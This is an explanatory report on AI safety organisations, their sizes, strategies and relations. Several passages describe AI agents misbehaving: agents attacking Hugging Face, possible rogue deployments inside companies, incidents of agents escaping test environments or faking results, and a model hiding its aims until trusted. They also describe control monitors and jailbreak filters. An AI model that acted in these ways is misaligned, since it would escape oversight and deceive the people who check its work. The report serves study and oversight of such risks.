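# Cooperation and competition among AI safety organisations, and how their strategies differ

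## What AI safety organisations are and how many there are

An AI safety organisation is a body, or a team within one, whose main purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These risks can be as severe as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an introduction for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the usual examples. Highly intelligent AI systems could escape human control, a small group could use them to gain lasting power over everyone else, or malicious users could use them to design new biological weapons.

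Gage notes in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, that AI safety groups use the word "safety" to refer to extinction risk, while AI ethics groups use it to refer to bias and discrimination. This ambiguity makes it hard to count the organisations.

Each organisation has a theory of change, the series of steps by which it expects its work to reduce risk. GovAI, for example, is a research institute that studies how governments and companies should handle AI. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives its mission as helping decision-makers through the transition to advanced AI, by producing analysis for them and by training people with the expertise that their institutions lack. For the analysis to reduce risk, a researcher has to publish a study of, say, which AI capabilities would raise the risk of a biological attack, officials or company staff have to read it and change a rule because of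 it, and the changed rule has to make an attack less likely. GovAI controls only the first of these steps. A protest group instead relies on public anger and frightened legislators. Much of the disagreement in the field is between people who agree about the danger but disagree about which theory of change will work.

### Five kinds of organisation and the bodies around them

Company safety teams work inside frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable models. Their members can study a model before its release and argue with the people who decide how to train it, but they are paid by a company that is racing to build more such models.

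Independent research groups do technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Some are nonprofits, such as Redwood Research, which works on ways to use a model safely even if it tries to evade oversight, and the Alignment Research Center, whose work is more theoretical. Others are university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

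Evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models or safety claims. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive their users.

Governance institutes study the laws, standards and institutions that could reduce risks from AI. Examples include GovAI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London.

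Advocacy groups try to persuade lawmakers or the public. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in the development of more capable AI, either agreed to by companies or imposed by law. ControlAI lobbies legislators, and the Future of Life Institute organises open letters and public campaigns.

Some organisations do more than one type of work, or switch from one to another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the field, spent two decades on mathematical research and then turned to advocacy in 2024. The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy, and also supports other people's research because, according to its *Field Building Projects*, the problem is too big for any single lab.

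Besides these five kinds, other bodies fund the work, test models for governments or supply recruits. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, and many participants go on to jobs in the field.

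In the United States, an organisation's legal form also limits what it can do. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, but the charity may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. Super PACs now work on both sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future started in 2025 to discourage regulation, with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the quarter, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the super PACs on the safety side as a major funding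 force in the midterm elections.

### From a few institutes to a field

The field barely existed before 2015. The lists in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) contain ten entries from before that year, one of which is a single professor, Roman Yampolskiy. The others include MIRI (2000), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005, closed in 2024), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (2014). Google DeepMind (2010) is also on the lists, and those who feared AI and those who built it have overlapped from the beginning. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to warn the world of extinction from AI, also helped launch DeepMind. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, introduced DeepMind's founders to an early investor.

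Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, did much to turn a handful of institutes into a field. Its members favoured large problems that few people worked on, and AI risk met both criteria. The movement brought donors, above all Open Philanthropy. It also brought recruits, partly through 80,000 Hours, which has argued since 2016 that AI could be catastrophic and steers graduates towards work on the problem. The shared funders, friendships and online forums that came out of the movement still make it easy for organisations to contact one another. But this history has also left the field with a narrow base of support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the AI safety movement may not get what it wants without a much broader one.

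Most of the growth is recent. More than fifty of the still-active technical organisations on the 2025 list were founded in 2021 or later.

### McAleese's count

McAleese published that list in September 2025, updating a similar exercise from 2022. McAleese found organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. For organisations that also do other work, McAleese guessed what fraction of the staff to include.

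| | Technical research | Governance, advocacy and other non-technical work |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs, 2022 estimate | about 300 | about 100 |
| FTEs, 2025 estimate | 604 | about 500 |
| Active organisations, 2025 | 67 | 45 to 49 |
| Fitted growth in organisations | 24% a year | about 30% a year |
| Fitted growth in FTEs | 21% a year | about 30% a year |
| Shape of the fitted curve | exponential | straight line |

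The total is about 1,100 FTEs, up from about 400 three years earlier. Some copies of the count give 620 technical FTEs at 68 organisations, because an early version listed Apart Research twice. The non-technical figures are 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in the text, but 45 and 489 in the table below it.

The growth rates are more doubtful than the totals. Exponential growth of 21% a year doubles a number in a little over three and a half years, and technical staff did roughly double between the two estimates. But non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500 in three years, which is about 70% a year, far above the fitted 30%. Part of that jump probably comes from a wider search. The 30% can only be an average of some sort, because a straight line adds the same number of people each year and so has no constant percentage growth. The fit also gives every organisation its 2025 headcount in each year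 since it began, so it counts thirty safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

The lists show that the field consists mostly of very small groups. Over half of the active technical organisations have five FTEs or fewer, while the six largest have 210 of the 604 FTEs. The biggest entry on each list is a government body: the UK AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff, and the European AI Office, also with 50 staff. Excluding these two and the American institute lowers the total by about 135. Advocacy groups have only 79 FTEs in total, fewer than the technical safety staff listed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

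### What the count misses

Readers raised mostly sound objections to the count. A member of CHAI pointed out that it leaves out the many people who work on AI safety at places that do not call themselves AI safety organisations, particularly universities. The same reader said CHAI's own entry of 10 FTEs was too low and gave an inside estimate of 18. McAleese accepted the general point, agreeing that the figure counts people at AI safety organisations and is used as a stand-in for the size of the field.

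The technical list includes only one research group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. Yet Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the subject, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the groups behind such papers are in universities, so a search for organisations will overlook them.

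Some of the list's FTE figures are too high. It puts the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned advanced AI and the rest was broader ethics and humanities research. The researcher expected the same of other wide-ranging institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The list puts the China AI Safety and Development Association at 10 FTEs, but according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), it is a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own.

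The lists still seem to undercount more than they overcount. The contractor who wrote those notes found Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group with 34 employees that is on neither of the 2025 lists and would add more than 40% to the advocacy total. The counts of company staff are also uncertain. The lists have 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs at OpenAI. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a separate tally of safety staff at the leading companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). A summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives the tally as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Hiring alone can hardly explain the difference between the lists' 25 FTEs at OpenAI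 and Olson's 200 people. Olson's definition of a safety job is not public, and it may well include people who moderate content or write usage policies.

A better count may be coming. In the spring of 2026 MATS paid the contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its headcount and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* gives no totals but mentions a formal report for later in the year. It also shows why the count is difficult. One funder, Nick Fitz, appeared in a senior position at four organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, puts between 10% and 25% of its effort into AI risk and the rest into causes such as climate and global health. The contractor also found many websites that had a mission statement and a contact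 form but showed no later activity.

Only rough figures are available for 2026. If the fitted rates had held for another year, the 1,100 FTEs in September 2025 would have grown to about 1,400. Qureshi puts the number of people working on the most important problems from AI at "only a few thousand", a wider category than the staff of dedicated organisations. Earlier estimates were also imprecise. One from the same charity, *New 80,000 Hours estimate*, gave a central figure of 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000.

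### Four relations between organisations

At most a few thousand people work on AI safety, in well over a hundred organisations, so they are bound to interact. They do so in four ways, which are easy to confuse because the same two organisations can interact in several of these ways at once.

In joint action, organisations agree to do something together, such as sign a statement, back a bill or run a study. They have to agree on that action but on very little else. In March 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI were among the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

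Division of labour requires even less agreement, because one organisation can rely on another's work without the two having planned it. For example, the Center for AI Safety runs a computing cluster for outside researchers, and an evaluator tests models that a company's own safety team has already examined.

Two organisations compete for resources when they want the same grant, recruit or meeting with a senator. They may do so even if they agree about everything.

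Organisations can also oppose one another's aims, so that one's success is a setback for the other. The protesters who rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office wanted the company to stop doing what it exists to do. Anthropic also has 40 technical safety staff on McAleese's list, more than any other company. One way to tell rivalry from opposition is to imagine that both sides had all the money and staff they could use. This would end a rivalry over resources, but opponents could use them to run bigger campaigns against each other.

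## How research and testing organisations expect to reduce risk

Company safety teams, independent researchers and evaluators all study open questions about AI systems, such as how to stop a model from misbehaving or how much damage it could do, but they differ in who has to act on the findings. A company's safety team can build a new method into the company's own models. A nonprofit has to persuade a company to adopt its method, and an evaluator needs a company or a government to respond when its tests find a problem. Other groups doubt that today's methods can ever make very capable AI safe, and are looking for different ones.

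### Safety teams inside frontier AI companies

Anthropic has explained at length why people who fear advanced AI might build it. Its theory of change has four steps:

1. The company trains models that are among the most capable in the world.
2. Its safety researchers use those models to develop safety methods and to learn how dangerous the models are.
3. The company builds the methods into its own products.
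4. Rival companies copy the methods, or governments make them compulsory.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the case for training frontier models. It argues that many of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how a method's performance changes as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models prove very dangerous, only work with large models can produce convincing evidence of it. These reasons support having access to frontier models, which a researcher could in principle get without working for a company that trains them. Anthropic's further reason for training them is that an organisation also has to know how to get safety research into real systems quickly. *The Checklist*, a later essay from inside Anthropic, says that staying close to the frontier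 is perhaps the company's top priority, subject to safety constraints.

How the researchers use the models depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic described three scenarios in 2023. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are nearly sufficient, and Anthropic's safety work makes little difference. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic hopes to contribute by finding safe ways to train powerful models and spreading those methods. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic would gather evidence of this and warn others. It would then have to campaign against its own main product, based on signs that it expects to be hard to spot.

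*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how one safety method reached Anthropic's products. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025. The company wanted its models to refuse to help novices make chemical and biological weapons, even when users tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers, but much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the filters into the production systems and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that offer Anthropic's models on other platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes the models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like Anthropic's responsible scaling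 policy (RSP), a public document about the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more capable. He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

### Karnofsky's case for measures that do not slow companies down

Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. Under the original policies, if a model had a certain dangerous ability, the developer had to have certain safeguards in place before going further. Many people took Anthropic's version as a promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The third version, which Karnofsky led and Anthropic released in February 2026, drops that implied promise. The safeguards that would make AI safe worldwide are now recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic itself publishes Risk Reports on all its models and a roadmap of its safety goals, and is moving towards outside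 review of the reports.

His principle is to get the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", for practical reasons. Burdensome rules with small benefits use up the time of the employees who care most about safety, since they often do the work of complying. People who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. If this goes on for long, a much wider group may come to dislike safety work.

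Anthropic's preparations for more capable models strengthened this view. The old policy implied that models past certain thresholds would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky sees no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. So the target produced little urgency. It also put enormous pressure on staff to find that no model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have forced a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also lists this perverse incentive among the company's justifications for the change.

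Safety measures that place little burden on companies are also more likely to spread. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without holding the industry back, so it is easier to pass a law that requires what companies already do. As companies adopt more measures that do not slow them down, governments can make more of them compulsory. This has partly worked so far. By February 2025, METR had listed at least eight companies with frontier safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Karnofsky notes that much of the most promising regulation consists of requiring companies to have such a policy, but he does not think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

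The value of modest safety measures depends on how much extra effort improves the chance of a good outcome. Some people picture an S-shaped curve, on which that chance stays near zero until effort is far above today's level and then climbs steeply. If they are right, a better filter or tighter security would change almost nothing at today's level of effort, and only drastic measures would be worth the trouble. Karnofsky rejects this picture and expects each small improvement to lower the risk a little. Nobody can yet measure the curve, so the disagreement will probably last. Even Karnofsky does not expect voluntary measures to make the risk low. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that this would take government policy.

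Critics of company safety teams usually complain that the teams help to build the technology they fear. A company that stays at the frontier adds talent and money to the race, and its safety methods can make its models easier to sell. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the trade-off was difficult. Karnofsky replies that many of Anthropic's competitors do not want to slow down. He told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic dropped out, they would welcome the news and find it easier to recruit. He would expect AI progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. Other things being equal, he would prefer slower progress, but he thinks such an exit would do more harm than good.

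In this reply, Karnofsky accepts that safety-minded companies speed AI up somewhat, so their safety work has to be worth more than the lost time. He does not measure either. He also has a large financial stake in the answer, because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president.

Others doubt that a company will keep an expensive safeguard once it starts to hurt the business. TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. On LessWrong, one reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected responsible scaling policies to work by influencing regulation. METR's first description of these policies already had an escape clause for developers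 whose rivals rushed ahead. A defender of the new version accepted that such regulation had become extremely unlikely, and said that the policy now relied on transparency instead. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects to this reliance on transparency. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants transparency laws first and binding rules later, which the article considers far too slow for the dangers he describes.

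### Independent research groups

Redwood Research uses the term "AI control" for its work on models that may try to evade oversight. In a simple control scheme, a weaker model that the developer trusts reads a stronger model's output and passes the most suspicious parts to a human reviewer. Researchers then test the scheme by having a model attempt sabotage.

For its research to reduce risk, Redwood Research has to pick a problem that AI companies will soon face, show that its method works on the models it can access, and get companies to adopt it. The method then has to keep working as models become more capable. Redwood reports that AI companies have built on its control work, but a company's researchers can build on a published idea without the company using it routinely.

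FAR.AI, another Berkeley nonprofit, takes on research that is too expensive for universities but too far from a product for companies to pay for. Its researchers helped show that KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, loses to an opponent trained to exploit its blind spots, even though amateurs can beat that opponent. This showed that a very capable system can have glaring weaknesses. The finding reduces risk only if developers look for such weaknesses in their own models and find a way to fix them.

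Groups like these mostly avoid the criticism that they speed up AI, because they do not train frontier models. They can also study what they like. However, they have less access to the newest systems. If Anthropic is right that some problems appear only in frontier models, a method that works on public models may fail on the most advanced ones.

A bigger weakness is that nobody has to adopt the results. Adoption can be hard even within a company. When Anthropic worked on jailbreaks, it had advantages that an outside group lacks: a public goal, support from its leaders and a Responsible Scaling Officer who met regularly with people in many departments. It still needed help from busy employees who had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous.

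Independent researchers can respond by developing methods that cost companies little to use. A company wants to know when an agent is deleting a customer's files, whatever its managers think about human extinction, and a monitor that catches this may also catch sabotage. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, similarly thinks that a very small "safety tax", the extra cost of building AI safely, can bring large benefits. Companies also sometimes invite outsiders to test their systems. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. But a company will probably adopt methods that make a model slower, weaker or later to market only if a law or a serious accident forces it to.

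### Evaluators

Under the RSPs that METR proposed in September 2023, evaluators would test whether a model had a dangerous ability, and the company's own policy would specify what it had to do next. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's new policy, one commenter guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into plans of this kind. Another replied that METR and Apollo Research had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier. Anthropic's new policy no longer commits the company to pause after a bad test result.

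METR now aims to publish evidence about what AI systems can do and how well safeguards work, so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. A commenter who hires for METR described the approach in the same discussion as "boring and neutral", intended to explain rather than persuade. This could reduce risk if political will rises later and METR can help governments use it well, or if outside reviewers find problems that companies have missed. The measurements would have to be accurate, early enough and clear enough for people with power to act on, and those people would have to be willing to act.

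Accurate measurement is becoming harder. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, Cotra, a METR researcher, points out that models soon reach the top of any benchmark, and that even a perfect score on current ones would not show that an AI system could take over the world. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes METR as saying that it and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to build benchmarks fast enough. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help with staff and computing, but money helps less when a model hides its intentions. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for an AI system that wanted power might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything.

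Evaluators may also test at the wrong time. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

METR had already tried testing whole companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", operating on their own without anyone's knowledge or approval. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards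 would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Any company could have left the pilot silently, and METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Even a careful assessment can be hard to act on. Karnofsky describes a wide grey zone in which nobody can make a convincing case that the risk from a model is either low or high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it turned on extra protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An honest evaluator will often have to report equally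 inconclusive results, which a government reluctant to regulate can treat as a reason to wait.

A review from May 2026 shows how an evaluator can correct a company's reasoning about risk. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. The evidence relied on an internal survey about how people used the model, but the sample was too small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review did not test what Anthropic would have done if METR had judged the model too dangerous to use.

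Critics worry that tests will have no consequences. METR says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it does not claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR and Redwood both investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, but OpenAI limited the scope of their investigations. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in the same way. The article calls for a regulator that can force companies to hand over evidence.

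METR also wants investigators to have more power. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the subject to the US Senate in September 2026. Evaluators' findings therefore do reach lawmakers, who may not act on them.

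The UK AI Security Institute has a more direct route to reducing risk because it is part of a government. It tests leading models before their release and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It also uses its findings in daily contact with companies and national security agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules similar to the British approach for vetting models. However, the institute is a research body and cannot fine a company or block a release.

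Apollo can act on some of its findings without waiting for a regulator by building safety products. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and that it had a separate team for these products. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes one of them, Watcher, which monitors coding agents in real time. This gives Apollo a commercial interest in the industry it evaluates. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

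### Groups that look for different foundations

LawZero and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspect that the companies' current approach has flaws that more testing and patching will not remove.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched LawZero in 2025. He thinks much of the danger from AI comes from building agents, which pursue goals in the world. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm. Software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

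For LawZero's approach to work, researchers have to train a very capable system without accidentally giving it goals. The system's probabilities have to be accurate in unfamiliar situations, and it has to understand the world about as well as the agent it checks. Companies then have to install it and accept the cost, the delay and the blocked actions. Like any other independent group, LawZero could solve all the scientific problems and still fail to get companies to do this.

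ARC works on a more mathematical problem. Running a model many times and counting the failures, as ordinary testing does, reveals little about rare ones. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be three in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A model that waited for a rare chance to do harm would be even harder to catch, because that chance might never come up in the tests.

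ARC hopes to estimate how a neural network will behave by analysing its internal structure instead of sampling its output. It has to find a method that works on small networks and then extend it to models many millions of times larger. Developers would then have to use the method, and change or withdraw any model it showed to be dangerous.

In its 2023 strategy, Anthropic argues against starting from theory. There are too many possible systems and failures to explore by reasoning alone, so theorists may work on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. A more urgent objection is that research that begins with small networks or an unproven kind of AI system may finish too late if Anthropic's leaders are right that their models could cross dangerous thresholds by early 2028.

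If current methods are going to fail, working on them faster will not help. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, further work on existing techniques would mainly confirm that they fail, and an alternative would be worth having even if it came late. AI systems may also do much of the research. Karnofsky hopes that AI systems at about human level could do as much work in a few months as millions of people do in a year. Researchers would have to trust those systems to do the research honestly, even though its purpose is to find out whether such systems can be trusted. ARC may have an advantage, since people or software can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. LawZero would find it harder to check that a system has no hidden goals. Unless AI systems can do much of the research, ARC and LawZero need others to get them more time, for example through a pause.

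### Who has to act, and how soon

Companies can also obstruct some approaches more easily than others. An evaluator needs access that a company can refuse, while ARC can prove theorems without it. The times below are rough estimates.

| | Who must act | Time needed | Dependence on company access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | The company's own managers, then rivals or lawmakers | Months to put a method into the company's models, years to spread it by law | Total, since the teams work inside the company |
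| Independent research groups | Company staff who choose to adopt a method | Months to a few years | Moderate: much of the research can use public models, but adoption needs a company |
| Evaluators | Companies and governments that receive the results | Weeks or months for an assessment, with no deadline for a response | High, especially for unreleased models and incident investigations |
| Groups seeking different foundations | Researchers who must first make the idea work, then companies willing to change how they build or check AI | Probably years, unless AI speeds up the research | Low during the research, high when the method is ready for use |

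## How policy and campaigning organisations expect to reduce risk

Policy and campaigning organisations try to get governments to impose costly safety measures that AI companies are unlikely to adopt voluntarily. Some want rules that companies can follow while they keep building more capable models, and others want governments to stop companies from building them. They also disagree about whether to approach officials, legislators or the public first.

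### Governance research and advice to officials

GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, depend on officials to act on their analysis. Some governance researchers therefore prepare for a time when an accident or a sudden advance makes governments willing to act and in urgent need of a plan.

The Institute for Law & AI calls its approach "radical optionality". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 456* (2026) that governments would give themselves the tools they may need before powerful AI starts to disrupt the world. In *Import AI 468* (2026), he describes a similar effort by the think tank IFP, which published 23 ideas for dealing with the risks of automating AI research. Clark calls these ideas "low-regret", meaning that a government would lose little by adopting them even if the danger turned out to be small.

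Such work can reduce risk only if the researchers correctly guess which tools a government will need and the government pays for them before an emergency. When the emergency comes, someone in office has to know that the tools exist and be willing to use them.

Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI policy and advocacy for the research group Rethink Priorities in September 2025, thinks the field relies too much on research of this kind. Dickens thinks researchers would ideally spend 10 to 20 years writing reports until they reached a consensus, and then campaign for it, but expects that to be too late. Dickens would also rather spend a dollar on making officials willing to regulate AI than on making them better informed about it.

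This objection has less force against research that strict regulation would require. A government that wanted to halt AI development would need to know how to monitor the computer chips involved, and few people have worked out the details. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, a later post, Dickens makes an exception for MIRI's governance research because it starts from the policies that would prevent extinction. Dickens complains that most institutes start from what they could publish that is new.

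### Lobbying for incremental laws

Encode, the Secure AI Project, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the CAIS Action Fund (the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety) want laws that companies can obey without halting their work. These laws typically require companies to disclose their safety plans and incidents, to submit to audits, or not to punish whistleblowers.

A disclosure law reduces risk only if a legislature passes it, companies report honestly, and a regulator, a court or the press reacts strongly enough to make them change their behaviour. Audits encourage honest reporting because outsiders check the reports. Whistleblower protection helps when a company hides something, but only if an employee knows about it and is willing to risk their career to reveal it.

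Lobbyists can make it easier to pass a law by writing the bill themselves. According to Dickens, many legislators would support a safety bill but would never draft one. Dickens found very few people doing this work, even though ordinary law firms could do most of it. Dickens also cites evidence that connections matter. The 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that most factors did not predict whether an American lobbying campaign would succeed, but one of the best predictors was how many former government policymakers the campaign employed as lobbyists.

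A law that requires only disclosure would not stop a company from truthfully reporting a high risk and carrying on. Incremental lobbyists therefore need weak laws to lead to stronger ones. Dickens looked briefly at past cases and found that they did so more often than not. Environmental protections, for instance, started weak and became stronger. Some modest laws also create the means to enforce stricter ones. A government that already tracks large computing clusters can shut them down more easily.

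In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens guesses that soft rules will not prevent extinction, since nobody knows how to write rules that would, but supports them as a step in the right direction. Dickens's review had also proposed making each company's own safety policy legally binding, so that companies could not drop requirements once they failed to meet them. Five months later, Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause from its policy. A binding rule might have prevented that, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.

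### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI tells lawmakers directly that AI could kill everyone and asks them to prevent it. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* proposes first designing policies against superintelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The next step is to explain these policies to everyone with a part in the democratic process, from legislators to civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position.

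The policies come from *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan meant to hold off the danger for at least 20 years. Governments would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, and abilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research. They would license advanced AI development, and before running a system, a developer would have to show that it would not use forbidden abilities. ControlAI expects a few countries to pass such laws first and then build pressure for a treaty.

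*The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, by the plan's originator, explains the reasoning behind it. A campaign has to get people's attention, inform them, persuade them and get them to act. The essay argues that most policy organisations treat persuasion as the difficult part, so they worry about seeming respectable and avoid the subject of extinction. ControlAI found that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence, and that people need little persuading to care about staying alive. It therefore informs lawmakers directly, through cold emails and in-person briefings.

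*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-writer, is the fullest assessment of the results. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest. Between December 2024 and May 2026, about three ControlAI staff collected signatures from 125 British lawmakers, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

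The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed, though the ranking depends on what is counted. At Westminster alone, ControlAI gained about 70 supporters a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but it began with a sympathetic press and 61% of the public on its side. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, has averaged about 45 MPs and peers a year.

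A more serious doubt is that a lawmaker could sign the statement without wanting a halt. It mentions extinction and describes superintelligence as a threat to national security, but it asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". One critic who replied to *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* looked up five of the MPs on the list and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another thought that informing lawmakers might be enough to get their signatures on a vague statement, but that a law that cost companies a lot of money would require persuasion.

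A better test came in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to back a bill to ban superintelligence and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). That is much more open support for a ban than was expected by the experts who had warned ControlAI not to raise the subject. But ministers largely decide which bills become law in Britain, and ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

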